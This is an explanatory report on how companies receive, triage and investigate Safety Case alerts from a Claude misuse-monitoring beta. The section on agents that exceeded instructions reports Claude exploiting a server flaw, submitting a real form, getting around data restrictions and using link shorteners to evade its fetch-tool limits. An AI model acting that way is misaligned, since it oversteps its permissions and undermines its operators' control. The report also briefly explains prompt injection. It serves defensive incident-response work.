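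This problem is harder for companies that sell products built on Claude. Cognition, which makes AI software engineers, said in Anthropic's September announcement that under EFS customer data and identities "never leave our side". A Safety Case could then include Cognition's key but not the customer's identity, and Cognition would have to work out which customer sent the requests.

### How a case might point to the transcripts

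Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts, so the team must have some way to identify them, though we can only infer how. In the simplest design, the Safety Case would list the transcripts' file locations in the customer's bucket. It could instead give the ID that Claude's API attaches to each response, and a company that logs those IDs could then find the same request in its own application's records. If the Safety Case gives only an API key and a time span, the analyst will have to search for the transcripts, which could take hours for a program that sends thousands of requests a day.

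A list of locations could be long, because a best-of-N attack involves hundreds of prompts and an operation that uses subagents might involve dozens of sessions. The list is also useful only while the transcripts exist. If a company deletes its transcripts after 30 days and a suspicious pattern began four weeks ago, the analyst has about two days to open the first one. The company could avoid this deadline by suspending deletion for flagged transcripts as soon as a case arrives.

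### Why the alert leaves the conversation out

Dozens of analysts may work from the same queue in a large company's SIEM, sometimes including staff from an outside security contractor, and most of them won't have clearance to read privileged legal material or details of an unannounced merger. If each alert included the conversation, the SIEM would hold a second copy of some of the company's most sensitive text, with its own encryption keys and deletion schedule. Because the alerts omit the text, the company can send them to everyone who handles alerts and keep the conversations in one restricted bucket.

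Leaving out prompts and responses may also help Anthropic keep its promises. On the Claude Platform, the API probably returns records from a copy on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic can keep that copy without storing any of the customer's conversations, provided the case really contains no prompts or responses.

An alert that names an employee can be sensitive even without conversation text, because everyone with access to the queue learns that the employee is under suspicion. Companies usually limit that knowledge to a few investigators, since the employee could destroy evidence if guilty, or lose colleagues' trust despite being innocent. The suspect might also work in security and read the queue. Sending cases that name a person to a restricted queue would be safer.

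The main drawback is that an analyst can't judge the case from the alert alone. An alert about malware on a laptop typically includes the name of the file and the command that started it, and a junior analyst can often close it within minutes. With a Safety Case, the same analyst could check whether the key belongs to the company's penetration testers, or whether someone has started using it from another country. Neither check shows what the person asked Claude to do, so the case has to go to a colleague who can open the bucket and has clearance for the material in it.

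A bank may have only a handful of people who qualify, and frequent false alarms would quickly fill their time. That burden seems fair for firms that refused to let Anthropic's reviewers read their conversations. A company with less sensitive data benefits less from the separation and could reasonably give its ordinary analysts access to the transcripts.

### Collecting a case from storage or through an API

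Anthropic said in September that signals would be "sent directly to customers". FIS, which supplies technology to banks, likewise expected EFS to route flags straight to its security team. Pogorelec's November account suggests a more active role for customers, whose security teams retrieve a Safety Case from their cloud storage or access it through an API. The two accounts are compatible if the provider delivers the case to the customer's storage and the customer has to check for it. Neither account mentions an email or a message to the analyst on call.

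A company that uses the storage path can build its own notifications. Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage can both send a message when a new file arrives, and a small program can turn that message into a ticket or a phone alert. A company that uses the API would probably have to poll, which means checking for new cases at regular intervals. Polling every five minutes adds almost no delay, but polling once a day could leave a case waiting much longer than the ShinyHunters affiliates needed for their break-in.

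The customer's access policies determine who can fetch a case from storage. If the cases and the transcripts arrive in the same bucket, the program that collects alerts for the SIEM should have permission to read only the cases. Permission to read the whole bucket would be easier to set up, but it would let anyone who took control of that program read every stored conversation.

Access through the API is less clear. An ordinary Claude key should not be enough to read Safety Cases, because a thief with a stolen key could use it to check whether anyone had noticed the theft. Anthropic already uses narrow permissions elsewhere, such as in the Claude Console, where only administrators with a specific permission see the card for HIPAA settings. A team should ask whether Safety Cases have a similar permission, and whether the API records who fetched each one.

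The API may also differ depending on how Claude is deployed. AWS or Google runs the monitoring on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, so the API there is presumably theirs. A bank that runs its payments program on the Claude Platform and its research tools on Bedrock should plan to collect alerts from both.

An intruder who gains administrative control of the company's cloud account could delete a stored Safety Case before anyone reads it. Locking files against deletion for a fixed period and promptly copying each case to a SIEM outside that account would both help. Both storage services support such locks.

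Delivery can also fail without anyone noticing. If an employee changes the bucket's permissions by mistake, new cases may stop arriving, and the team could assume there were none. Assuming that the bucket and the API both deliver every case, a team could catch this by regularly comparing the cases in each. It could also ask Anthropic for a harmless test case to confirm that an alert reaches the analyst on call.

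### Getting a case into the SIEM

Pogorelec reports that companies can integrate Safety Cases into a SIEM but doesn't say how. Normally, a collector fetches each new record and a parser maps its fields to the SIEM's, so that "key" or "time" means the same thing in alerts from every source. A rule then opens a ticket and assigns it to a team. The parser depends on the record's format, which Anthropic could change during the beta, so companies would be wise to store the original records as well as the parsed ones.

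This lets analysts compare the Safety Case with everything else the company has logged. In the bank's example, the SIEM might show that malware infected an engineer's laptop on Monday, the day before the thief first used the payments key. The monitor checks only Claude traffic, so it can't connect the two events. The SIEM can connect them automatically, but only if the case includes something to match on, such as a key or a time span.

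Anthropic already has another service that supplies data to SIEMs, the Compliance API, which gives a company's software access to records of how its staff use Claude. Anthropic offers it to Claude Enterprise and Claude Platform customers and lists ready-made integrations from SIEM vendors and other security companies. There is no sign yet that the API carries Safety Cases, so a company shouldn't assume that an existing connection will pick them up. It would be a natural way to deliver them, though, and the integrations could save customers from writing their own collectors.

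The Compliance API also handles content differently, providing access to chats and files as well as activity logs, according to Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions*. Many companies will use EFS for the programs they build and the chat product in Claude Enterprise for their staff. If such a company copies its employees' chats into the SIEM, its analysts can already read them there, regardless of what the Safety Cases leave out.

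A Safety Case may stay in the SIEM long after the company has deleted the transcripts. Security teams often keep alerts for a year or more, and Anthropic keeps the Compliance API's activity feed for six years. Once the transcripts are gone, nobody can check whether the accusation in the case is true. The analyst who closes a case should therefore record the outcome and the reasons for it in the SIEM while the transcripts still exist, without quoting from them.

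## How a company investigates a flagged case

When a Safety Case arrives, the customer's security team has to review the flagged transcripts and report back to Anthropic, according to Abdullahi. Anthropic's set-up instructions for EFS may add other duties. The rest of the investigation is ordinary incident response: choosing who reads the transcripts, tracing the person or program behind them, checking other logs, cutting off access and writing up the result.

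The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends in its Special Publication 800-61, revised in April 2025, that a security team work out what happened and why, keep a reliable record of its own actions, contain the incident and then remove the cause. The guidance is voluntary for private companies. It applies to incidents of every kind, so a team has to adapt it to conversations with an AI model.

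### Reading the transcripts

The team first needs a reviewer with clearance for the material. Nobody can be sure what a transcript contains before opening it, but the key used for the requests is usually a good clue. If the key belongs to a bank's merger advisers, the reviewer should be someone already allowed to see their deals. A law firm might send every case to a lawyer in its general counsel's office. The reviewer also shouldn't report to the person under suspicion.

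The reviewer should make a protected copy of the flagged files before reading anything. For records that a company exports from Claude, Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends saving the source, the search that produced them, the time and a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file). The same precautions make sense for EFS transcripts, because a case against an employee could end up in court.

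A long agent run can be too long to read in full. The reviewer can usually start with the last request, which repeats nearly everything that came before it. If the program trims or summarizes older messages to save space, the reviewer has to go back to earlier requests for the missing parts.

The reviewer also has to separate what the employee asked for from what Claude did. Sometimes the harmful instruction came from an attacker, who planted it in a web page or document in the hope that an agent would read and follow it. This technique is called prompt injection. To find such an instruction, the reviewer has to check the material the agent read as well as what the employee typed.

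A transcript may not show who sent the request, especially if hundreds of people use one program. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* advises customers to log the ID returned with every response, along with the application, user or conversation that produced the request. This log is meant to help customers identify conversations that Anthropic's staff have opened, but it would work just as well for a Safety Case if the stored transcript includes the ID.

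### What other Claude records can add

The most useful of Anthropic's other records come through the Compliance API. Its Activity Feed lists events such as sign-ins, settings changes and new API keys. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, events normally become searchable within a minute, and many include an IP address and the software that made the request. An investigator can compare the IP address with the company's network and laptop logs, and the user's ID with the company's sign-in records. Anthropic recommends matching on the ID instead of the email address, because the email address can change.

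The feed does not log requests to the model, according to Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API*, so someone with a stolen API key could send a thousand prompts without creating an entry. It does record events around those requests, such as someone creating a key or uploading a file, which can help investigators. Elastic, which makes SIEM software, points out in its guide to monitoring Claude that a new API key from an unfamiliar address means much more if it follows a suspicious sign-in.

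The Compliance API can also return whole conversations, but only from Claude Enterprise products. It excludes prompts and responses exchanged by a program using an API key. It also excludes Claude Code when a company runs it with a Claude Console key or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, as well as local sessions (those on users' own machines) under ZDR. The EFS beta largely covers routes whose conversations the Compliance API can't return, so the investigator will depend on the customer's bucket.

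The table compares the main records. OpenTelemetry is a common format in which programs report each step of their work to a monitoring system.

| Record | What it adds | With ZDR | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity Feed | Sign-ins, new keys, settings changes, file uploads | Probably yes, because it holds no conversations | Claude Enterprise and the Claude Platform |
| Compliance API conversations | Prompts, responses and tool use | Not for local sessions | Claude Enterprise products |
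| OpenTelemetry export (beta) | The steps a program or agent took | Yes, if the feature that produced the data is eligible | Claude Platform |
| Cloud provider's logs | Which cloud account sent a request, and when | Depends on the company's settings | Amazon Bedrock, Google-managed deployments and Microsoft Foundry |

The Activity Feed also appears to work on Claude Platform on AWS, since Anthropic uses it there to tell customers when its staff have viewed their content. It is less clear whether the feed covers the Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud, so customers there may want to ask Anthropic. A company with only a standalone Claude Console organization can use the feed but no other part of the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*.

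OpenTelemetry provides much of the missing information about agents. According to Elastic, the Compliance API doesn't show which tools an agent called, which files it touched or who approved each command, but Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can send that information over OpenTelemetry. Anthropic offers a similar export for the API and counts it as eligible under both Legacy ZDR and EFS ZDR. The exported data is stored in the monitoring service the company chose, so the company may have a second store of sensitive data to protect.

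The ready-made SIEM integrations don't all cover the same products. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* describes Datadog's integration as collecting sign-ins, administrative activity and API key changes from the Claude Platform, and Cribl's as covering both the Claude Platform and Claude Enterprise. For several others, it mentions only Claude Enterprise. A bank that uses Claude mainly through its own programs could install one of those and get no data on its API keys.

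A company should turn on the Compliance API before it has a case to investigate, because the feed doesn't include most activity from before the API was turned on. Claude Platform customers have to arrange this with Anthropic. If they haven't done so when their first Safety Case arrives, the investigator won't be able to look up who created the API key involved.

Some entries are also easy to misread. Anthropic warns that an event under a user's name may come from a process Anthropic ran on that person's behalf. A "viewed" event means only that a Claude app loaded a chat or file, perhaps in the background. An investigator who took these entries literally could accuse an employee of opening a file they never saw.

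The record may also lack conversations with older models. A stolen key may work with several Claude models, but EFS exists for the Fable and Mythos lines, and it is unclear whether conversations with other models are also stored in the customer's bucket. If they aren't, and the company has ZDR for those models, the investigator may see only part of what the thief did. Bedrock customers can avoid this problem by storing prompts and responses in a private bucket for their own review, as Anthropic suggests.

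### Four possible findings

Most cases should end in one of four findings: an insider misused Claude, an outsider stole a credential, an agent exceeded its instructions, or the alert was false. The same transcript can fit more than one finding at first. A request to scan a server for weaknesses could come from a dishonest employee, a thief using an employee's stolen key, or a tester the company hired to do it.

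In an insider case, the evidence usually includes the employee's own login and laptop, along with instructions to Claude that are hard to explain as part of the job. The team should be discreet and secure the evidence before the employee learns of the investigation, then involve human resources and a lawyer. It can suspend the employee's access to Claude while they decide what to do. In its general advice to API customers, Anthropic similarly recommends having people review harmful prompts and restricting or removing users with high violation rates. One odd conversation may have an innocent explanation, so someone should ask for it before the company disciplines anyone.

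Speed matters more when a credential has been stolen. The team should disable the key, issue a new one and find out how the old one leaked, because a thief who still controls an engineer's laptop can copy the replacement. ReliaQuest, which sells a security operations platform, describes other common ways to contain an attack. It can disable a user's login, ban a malicious file from the company's computers or block a domain on the company's network. Disabling the login may not be enough, since an API key can keep working after the login is disabled. On Bedrock, the thief may have taken an AWS credential that also opens other systems, so the team has to check those too.

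If an agent exceeded its instructions, the employee who started it may have done nothing wrong. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from Anthropic's own testing and work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins it reported in July.

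The team should stop the agent, withdraw the permissions it misused and check every system it reached. If one of those systems belongs to someone else, the company may have to tell the owner. Some websites in Anthropic's cases belonged to US government agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency. The team should then fix the cause, which might be an overly broad permission or a planted instruction, because blaming the employee would not stop the agent from doing it again.

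Authorized security testing is probably the easiest false alarm to recognize, but the reviewer still has to check it. A genuine test has written approval that names the testers, the targets and the dates. If the transcripts show an attack on a system the approval doesn't name, the alert may be real even though the key belongs to the testing team. Giving testers their own key makes these cases quicker to close, but ignoring every alert from that key would let anyone who stole it work without being checked.

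### An invented example: the bank's payments key

This example continues the story of the stolen payments key. The bank and its logs are invented. The bank's payments program normally uses Claude from the bank's own servers during office hours, but the three ordinary-looking requests came at about 3:00 a.m. on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. A Safety Case reaches the bank's queue at 6:30 a.m. on Friday. Suppose it identifies the key and gives the times of the requests.

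The analyst on duty isn't cleared to read customers' payment data, so she sends the case to a colleague who is. Meanwhile, she checks the key. The bank hasn't approved any security tests that use it, and the payments program has no reason to run at three in the morning. She asks the payments team to move the program to a new key and then disables the old one. Customers don't notice the change. If the alert is false, the bank has lost perhaps half an hour's work.

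The extra evidence she could have gathered by leaving the key active and watching the intruder isn't worth the risk. An intruder can do a lot of damage in a few hours, as the ShinyHunters break-in showed.

The cleared reviewer saves a copy of the transcripts and reads the three requests together. All concern the same outside company, and none involves payments. Any of the program's several hundred users might be responsible.

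The bank logs the ID of every response that its payments program receives. The IDs of the three flagged responses aren't in that log, so somebody used the key directly instead of going through the program. An ordinary user of the program is unlikely to have done this, but an engineer with access to the key could have.

The Activity Feed contains no entries for the three requests, as expected. It does show that someone used the payments key on Wednesday to upload a file from an IP address outside the bank. The SIEM's records show that an engineer's laptop connected to the same address on Monday, shortly after malware infected the laptop. A settings file on the laptop contained the key.

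By Friday afternoon the reviewer concludes that an outsider stole the key. The laptop was switched off on all three nights and nothing else implicates the engineer, though he might have used the malware as cover. The team disconnects the laptop from the network, replaces every other credential stored on it and looks for further uses of the old key. The bank's lawyers consider how to warn the outside company. The reviewer records the finding, the evidence and the remaining doubt about the engineer, then prepares the report to Anthropic.

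The investigation goes quickly because the bank prepared for it. Without the response IDs, the reviewer would have had several hundred possible suspects. Nothing in Anthropic's records would have linked the requests to the laptop without the upload. The bank could still have replaced the key on Friday morning, but it might never have learned whether the culprit was an insider.

### How many alerts will be false

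Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if real misuse is rare. Anthropic has not published accuracy figures for EFS, so the numbers in this example are assumptions. A company has one million Claude sessions in a month, ten of them harmful. The monitor catches nine of the ten and raises a false alarm for one in every 10,000 harmless sessions.

The 999,990 harmless sessions produce about 100 false alarms. Nine of the ten harmful sessions also produce alerts, and the tenth produces none. The security team therefore receives about 109 alerts, of which roughly one in twelve is real.

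Suppose also that a false alarm takes an hour to close and a real case takes 20 hours. The table shows how the month's workload changes with the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1,000 | 9 | About 1% | About 1,180 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 100 | 9 | About 8% | About 280 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 10 | 9 | About 47% | About 190 |

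If an analyst has about 140 hours a month for casework, the workload in the middle row would take two full-time analysts, and the workload in the top row more than eight. All of them would need clearance to read the transcripts, which may be harder to arrange than their salaries. At the lowest rate, most of the work comes from real cases, so improving accuracy further would save little time.

Staffing also depends on when alerts arrive. A company needs about five people to keep one reviewer on duty around the clock, even if there is only enough casework for two full-time reviewers. The bank in the example avoided this by letting its ordinary analyst disable the key before anyone opened a transcript. A company that divides the work this way can keep its cleared reviewers on office hours, but it needs a list of keys that the night shift may disable without causing an outage, and ideally a spare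 key for every important program.

A smaller firm with 10,000 sessions a month and the same rates would get about one false alarm a month and one real alert a year. One trained person could easily handle that, but after eleven or twelve false alarms in a row, that person might close the real alert without reading it properly. Having a second person review every closed case would add little work.

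These figures count sessions, while a Safety Case describes a pattern that may cover many sessions. Nine harmful sessions could belong to one attack and arrive as a single case. False alarms could also come in groups, for instance when a week of security testing triggers 30 alerts that the team can close together. There might therefore be far fewer cases than the table suggests, though a case with dozens of transcripts would take longer to review.

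The customers quoted about EFS in Anthropic's September announcement and in Pogorelec's November article don't describe how many alerts arrived, how long a review took or how many alerts were false. The September statements came from the design phase, and the November one, from Cisco, is about control of data. The beta is so new that apparently no company has yet published an account of handling a Safety Case.

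Until one does, a company could start with a single workspace. Anthropic refers to individual workspaces being on EFS, which suggests that a customer can try it with one team before extending it to the rest. The company could then estimate its own false alarm rate from a month of that workspace's alerts, although a payments team's rate may be a poor predictor of the rate for penetration testers.

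## What the customer must report back, and what can follow

By Friday afternoon the bank in the example has cut off the thief and is ready to tell Anthropic what happened. Abdullahi says the customer's team "reports back to Anthropic". Pogorelec, who covered the beta on the same day, doesn't mention a report, and neither does Anthropic in its September announcement or on its API retention page.

Abdullahi's sentence doesn't make clear what the report must contain, when it is due, whether the contract requires it, or what happens if a customer disputes an alert or never answers. Customers should check Anthropic's EFS documentation and their own contracts for the answers, ideally before the first alert arrives. Until they find them, Anthropic's other terms give some idea of what to expect.

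### Whether the beta added a duty

In September Anthropic said that flags would go to the customer, whose "people take it from there". That could mean the matter ends with the customer. One company quoted in the announcement praised EFS for giving it control of "what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected". If the company now has to account for what it did, it has slightly less control than it described.

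Still, the two accounts don't conflict. In September, Anthropic described who would read the conversations and added that its own employees would not need to. A bank can investigate a case alone and then tell Anthropic the result. Anthropic may have added the report while preparing the beta, or it may have already planned it and left it out of the announcement. Abdullahi's wording would also fit a request that customers are free to ignore.

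### What the contract may require

Any formal duty to report back would most likely appear in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the main contract for particular services and override it if the two conflict. A large bank may have negotiated different rules about which document prevails, so its lawyers should check both documents.

A customer may have to answer Anthropic's questions about a case even if its contract has no clause on EFS. Anthropic's contract for schools requires the customer to "cooperate with reasonable requests for information". The US government version of Anthropic's commercial terms, published by the reseller Carahsoft, has a nearly identical section on following the usage policy. The standard business contract probably includes a similar duty, though each company would need to confirm this in its own copy.

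Under such a clause, the customer has to respond only when Anthropic asks, and the two sides can disagree about which requests are reasonable. Anthropic could reasonably ask whether the bank has disabled a stolen key. If Anthropic asked for the transcripts, the bank could object that it joined EFS to keep Anthropic's staff from reading them.

Bedrock customers may have different obligations, because Anthropic has had separate commercial terms for them. A company that uses Claude through both Bedrock and the Claude Platform should check both sets of terms, because one stolen laptop could expose credentials for both, and the company might then owe two reports.

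### What a useful report could contain

In a very short report, the bank could identify the case and explain that an outsider stole the payments key, that the bank disabled it on Friday morning, and that it is still looking for other uses of the key. Anthropic can understand all this without the text of the three requests.

The bank should leave out the engineer's name, since he is probably a victim. It also doesn't need to name the outside company the thief was studying. US banks must keep secret whether they have filed a suspicious activity report, which alerts the government to possible crimes, so the bank can't mention one to Anthropic.

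The IP address from which the thief uploaded a file could also help other customers. Anthropic could check whether anyone had used another company's key from the same address. If the EFS monitor examines each company's record separately, reports like this may be the main way to connect thefts at different companies. The bank's lawyers might hesitate to share the address, but it reveals little about the bank's clients.

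Anthropic could also use reports of false alarms to adjust the monitor, even though it has promised not to train its classifiers on the stored conversations. If customers reported that 90 of every 100 cases in one category were false alarms, Anthropic would learn that the category was unreliable, but it would have trouble finding out why without the conversations.

If the contract sets no deadline, a team could report a stolen key on the day it confirms the theft and send the full finding later. False alarms could wait for a weekly summary. A company should avoid promising a full report within a day, because a long agent run may take longer to read.

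### If the customer disagrees or doesn't answer

A customer that thinks an alert is false would presumably tell Anthropic and explain why. Anthropic couldn't check the explanation against the transcripts, but it could ask for other evidence, such as the written approval for a security test. A company might share that without revealing what its testers found.

It is unclear what happens to an EFS customer that never answers. Anthropic's simplest response would probably be to remove the customer from EFS. The customer would then have to either accept the default 30-day rule, under which Anthropic's approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, or stop using Fable and Mythos models. That would be a serious penalty for a bank that joined EFS to keep outsiders away from its files, even if its account stayed open.

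### What Anthropic learns without the transcripts

Anthropic's software creates each Safety Case on the Claude Platform and the other routes where Anthropic runs the monitor. Anthropic therefore presumably knows that the case exists, which customer it concerns and what kind of threat the monitor found. It is less clear how long Anthropic keeps that information or whether anyone there looks at it. Willing advises companies buying AI services to ask whether the provider retains safety signals as well as prompts and responses, and EFS customers have good reason to ask.

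Anthropic also has records from outside the monitor, such as the creation of a new key and probably results from the real-time classifiers. If the bank reports that it disabled the payments key on Friday morning, Anthropic should be able to confirm this from its own systems. It can't confirm that the thief was an outsider, because the evidence for that is in the bank's transcripts and logs.

Some companies also give Anthropic information about their own customers through an API feature called user profiles. The profiles contain no prompts or responses. They fall outside EFS ZDR, and Anthropic keeps each one until the company deletes it. A company that sells a product built on Claude should consider this before promising that its customers' identities never reach Anthropic.

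Anthropic probably learns much less on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, where the cloud provider runs the monitor. Anthropic might not know about a case until the customer or the provider reports it. The customer's report would then matter most on these deployments, unless it goes to the cloud provider instead.

### What Anthropic and the cloud providers can do

Anthropic can warn users who break its policies or terms, suspend them or end their access, according to its Transparency Hub, where it publishes enforcement figures. Users can appeal a ban. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 30 appeals. Most of these users were probably individuals, so the figures are a poor guide to how Anthropic would treat a large bank with its own account team.

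A business customer may have little recourse if Anthropic suspends it by mistake. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the commercial terms of June 2025 let Anthropic suspend API access without liability once it determines there is a security or compliance issue. The summary also says that disputes go to binding arbitration. Because the summary is automated, a customer should check the wording in its current contract. If the summary is right, a bank whose payments program stopped during a mistaken suspension might have to bear the losses itself.

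Anthropic would probably ask questions before suspending a customer of that size, especially one that is the victim of a theft. Suspending the whole bank over one stolen key would do more damage than disabling the key. Anthropic would have a stronger reason to suspend the account if the bank left the key active after several alerts, because the thief could keep using Claude against other companies.

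On Bedrock, the customer also has to answer AWS's questions or risk suspension. AWS wrote that rule for Bedrock abuse in general, not for EFS, but it is the clearest published penalty for failing to respond. Google would presumably handle any follow-up on Google-managed deployments under its own terms.

Anthropic's Covered Model policies still apply to customers who use a cloud provider, and Anthropic can ask the provider to cut off access, as it did with AWS in June over export controls. There is no public example of Anthropic asking a provider to cut off one EFS customer.

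### Legal deadlines that an alert can lead to

Reporting to Anthropic doesn't fulfil a company's legal duties to regulators, investors or the people whose data it holds. Those duties existed before EFS, but a company may learn from a Safety Case that one of them applies. The table gives three examples that could apply to a large bank. GDPR is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which sets disclosure rules for listed companies.

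| Rule | What the company must report | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | A personal-data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people's rights at risk | When the company becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours, to the data protection authority |
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that would matter to a reasonable investor | When the company determines that the incident is material | Four business days, in a public filing |
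| US banking regulators' incident rule | A computer-security incident that seriously disrupts the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to | When the bank determines that such an incident has occurred | 36 hours, to its main federal regulator |

These deadlines come from the original GDPR, the SEC rule as adopted in 2023 and the rule banks have had to follow since 2022. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches. Earlier that year, US banking groups asked the SEC to repeal its disclosure requirement. A company should confirm the current rules before writing these deadlines into its response plan.

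A Safety Case alone doesn't trigger any of these deadlines. The alert in the bank example concerned three requests about another company, and nothing in them showed that the thief had taken the bank's own data. But suppose the investigators find at 3 p.m. on Friday that the malware also copied records of European customers from the engineer's laptop. If the GDPR applies and the breach puts those customers at risk, the 72 hours include the weekend and end at 3 p.m. on Monday. If the risk is high, the bank must also tell the customers without undue delay.

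The other two rules probably wouldn't apply to the theft of one key that the bank replaced without interrupting payments. If the damage proved much worse and the bank determined on Monday that it was material, the SEC filing would be due on Friday. The SEC requires companies to assess materiality without unreasonable delay, so the bank couldn't put off that decision to delay the filing.

For the same reason, leaving alerts unread is risky. Each Safety Case a company stores is evidence of when it received a warning. If the bank opened Friday's case two weeks later and then discovered the stolen records, a regulator could ask why it hadn't known sooner. Companies with no one on duty at weekends should at least arrange for someone to check new cases for signs of stolen data.

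EFS also changes who is responsible if someone steals the transcripts. Anthropic notifies customers of a breach of data it retains, as its agreements require. Under EFS the transcripts are in the customer's bucket, so the customer would have to discover the theft and work out whom to tell. If the customer is a software company that processes personal data for its clients, the GDPR would require it to notify them without undue delay, and its contracts with them may set a shorter deadline.

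Sometimes a company's agent harms only outsiders. If it breaks into another organization's database, that organization may have to report the breach and will need to know what the agent took. No single rule covers all such cases, so the company's lawyers would have to check its contracts and the law in each country involved. Waiting for Anthropic to respond before warning the other organization would waste time that organization may need.

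### Can a company be trusted to investigate itself?

The obvious objection to EFS is that it relies on a company to report its own misconduct. A security chief might hesitate to accuse a senior executive, and managers might fear a suspension or a lawsuit. If an agent has broken into another organization's server and the owner hasn't noticed, the easiest course for the company is to fix the agent and keep quiet. Anthropic would then receive a report of a false alarm, which it couldn't check against the transcript.

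The company may also miss real misuse. Repeated false alarms can make a reviewer careless, and a small firm may have nobody who can recognize an attack spread across several sessions. Anthropic's threat investigators see attacks on many companies, so they would probably recognize some patterns that a bank's reviewer has never encountered.

The design works worst if the customer itself is the attacker. A company set up to hide a hacking group would receive Safety Cases about its own operation and could use them to learn which activity the monitor detects. Anthropic's eligibility check offers some protection, since a newly created company with no regulatory obligations should have trouble passing it. The check helps much less against an established company whose managers approve of the misuse.

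But when credentials are stolen, the company is a victim and wants the thief out as much as Anthropic does. The same usually applies when a dishonest employee works against the company. So the objection is strongest for misuse that benefits the company or would embarrass it, and weakest for the thefts Anthropic emphasized when explaining why monitoring was necessary.

One reason to let customers investigate is that they know things about their own systems that Anthropic doesn't. Anthropic's reviewer could read the thief's three requests but wouldn't know that the payments program never runs at 3 a.m., or that malware had infected an engineer's laptop. An outside reviewer would also struggle to tell an approved security test from an attack without asking the company. The company's own staff have records of these things and, in regulated firms, the clearance to read the transcripts.

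The realistic alternatives also have problems. Under the 30-day rule, some companies avoided the models, and Willing reported that others, including Microsoft, restricted internal use of them. The temporary ZDR arrangement lets eligible companies use Fable, but without monitoring across many requests. Sending a monitor's alerts to an imperfect investigator improves on that arrangement because someone can then find out about a stolen key.

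The design would be more convincing if someone outside the security team checked the team's work. A bank's internal auditors could reopen a random sample of closed cases each quarter, and bank examiners may be able to inspect the same files. A technology company with no such regulator could hire an outside law firm to review the sample. Anthropic could ask for the results, such as the number of wrongly closed cases, without seeing any conversations.

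### How OpenAI's system differs

OpenAI previewed a different approach, Private Safety Processing, in August. It also looks for misuse across related interactions, but it sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without exposing the prompts or responses, according to Axios. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

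Customers can keep the data on infrastructure they control or let OpenAI store it, encrypted with the customers' own keys. In August OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a broader rollout and a technical white paper for September. The system is only for eligible enterprise and API customers.

Because the signal goes to OpenAI, a customer can't hide a case by failing to report it. OpenAI could also notice similar signals from several companies and suspect one attacker, if the signals contain enough detail to compare. The drawback is that OpenAI learns of a possible problem even when the alert is false, perhaps before the customer can look into it.

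OpenAI can't tell from a narrow signal whether a suspicious request came from a thief or an approved tester. It would have to ask the customer, and it would have as much trouble checking the answer as Anthropic does. Customers should also ask whether they receive the signal. If they don't receive it, a company whose key was stolen would have to wait for OpenAI to warn it.

In practice the two systems may be fairly similar on the Claude Platform, where Anthropic presumably knows about each Safety Case. They probably differ more on Bedrock and Google-managed deployments. Anthropic could reduce the difference by having the cloud provider notify it of each new case, giving only the customer's name and the type of threat. Some banks would dislike even that, since a false alarm about one of their employees would then reach Anthropic before anyone had investigated it.
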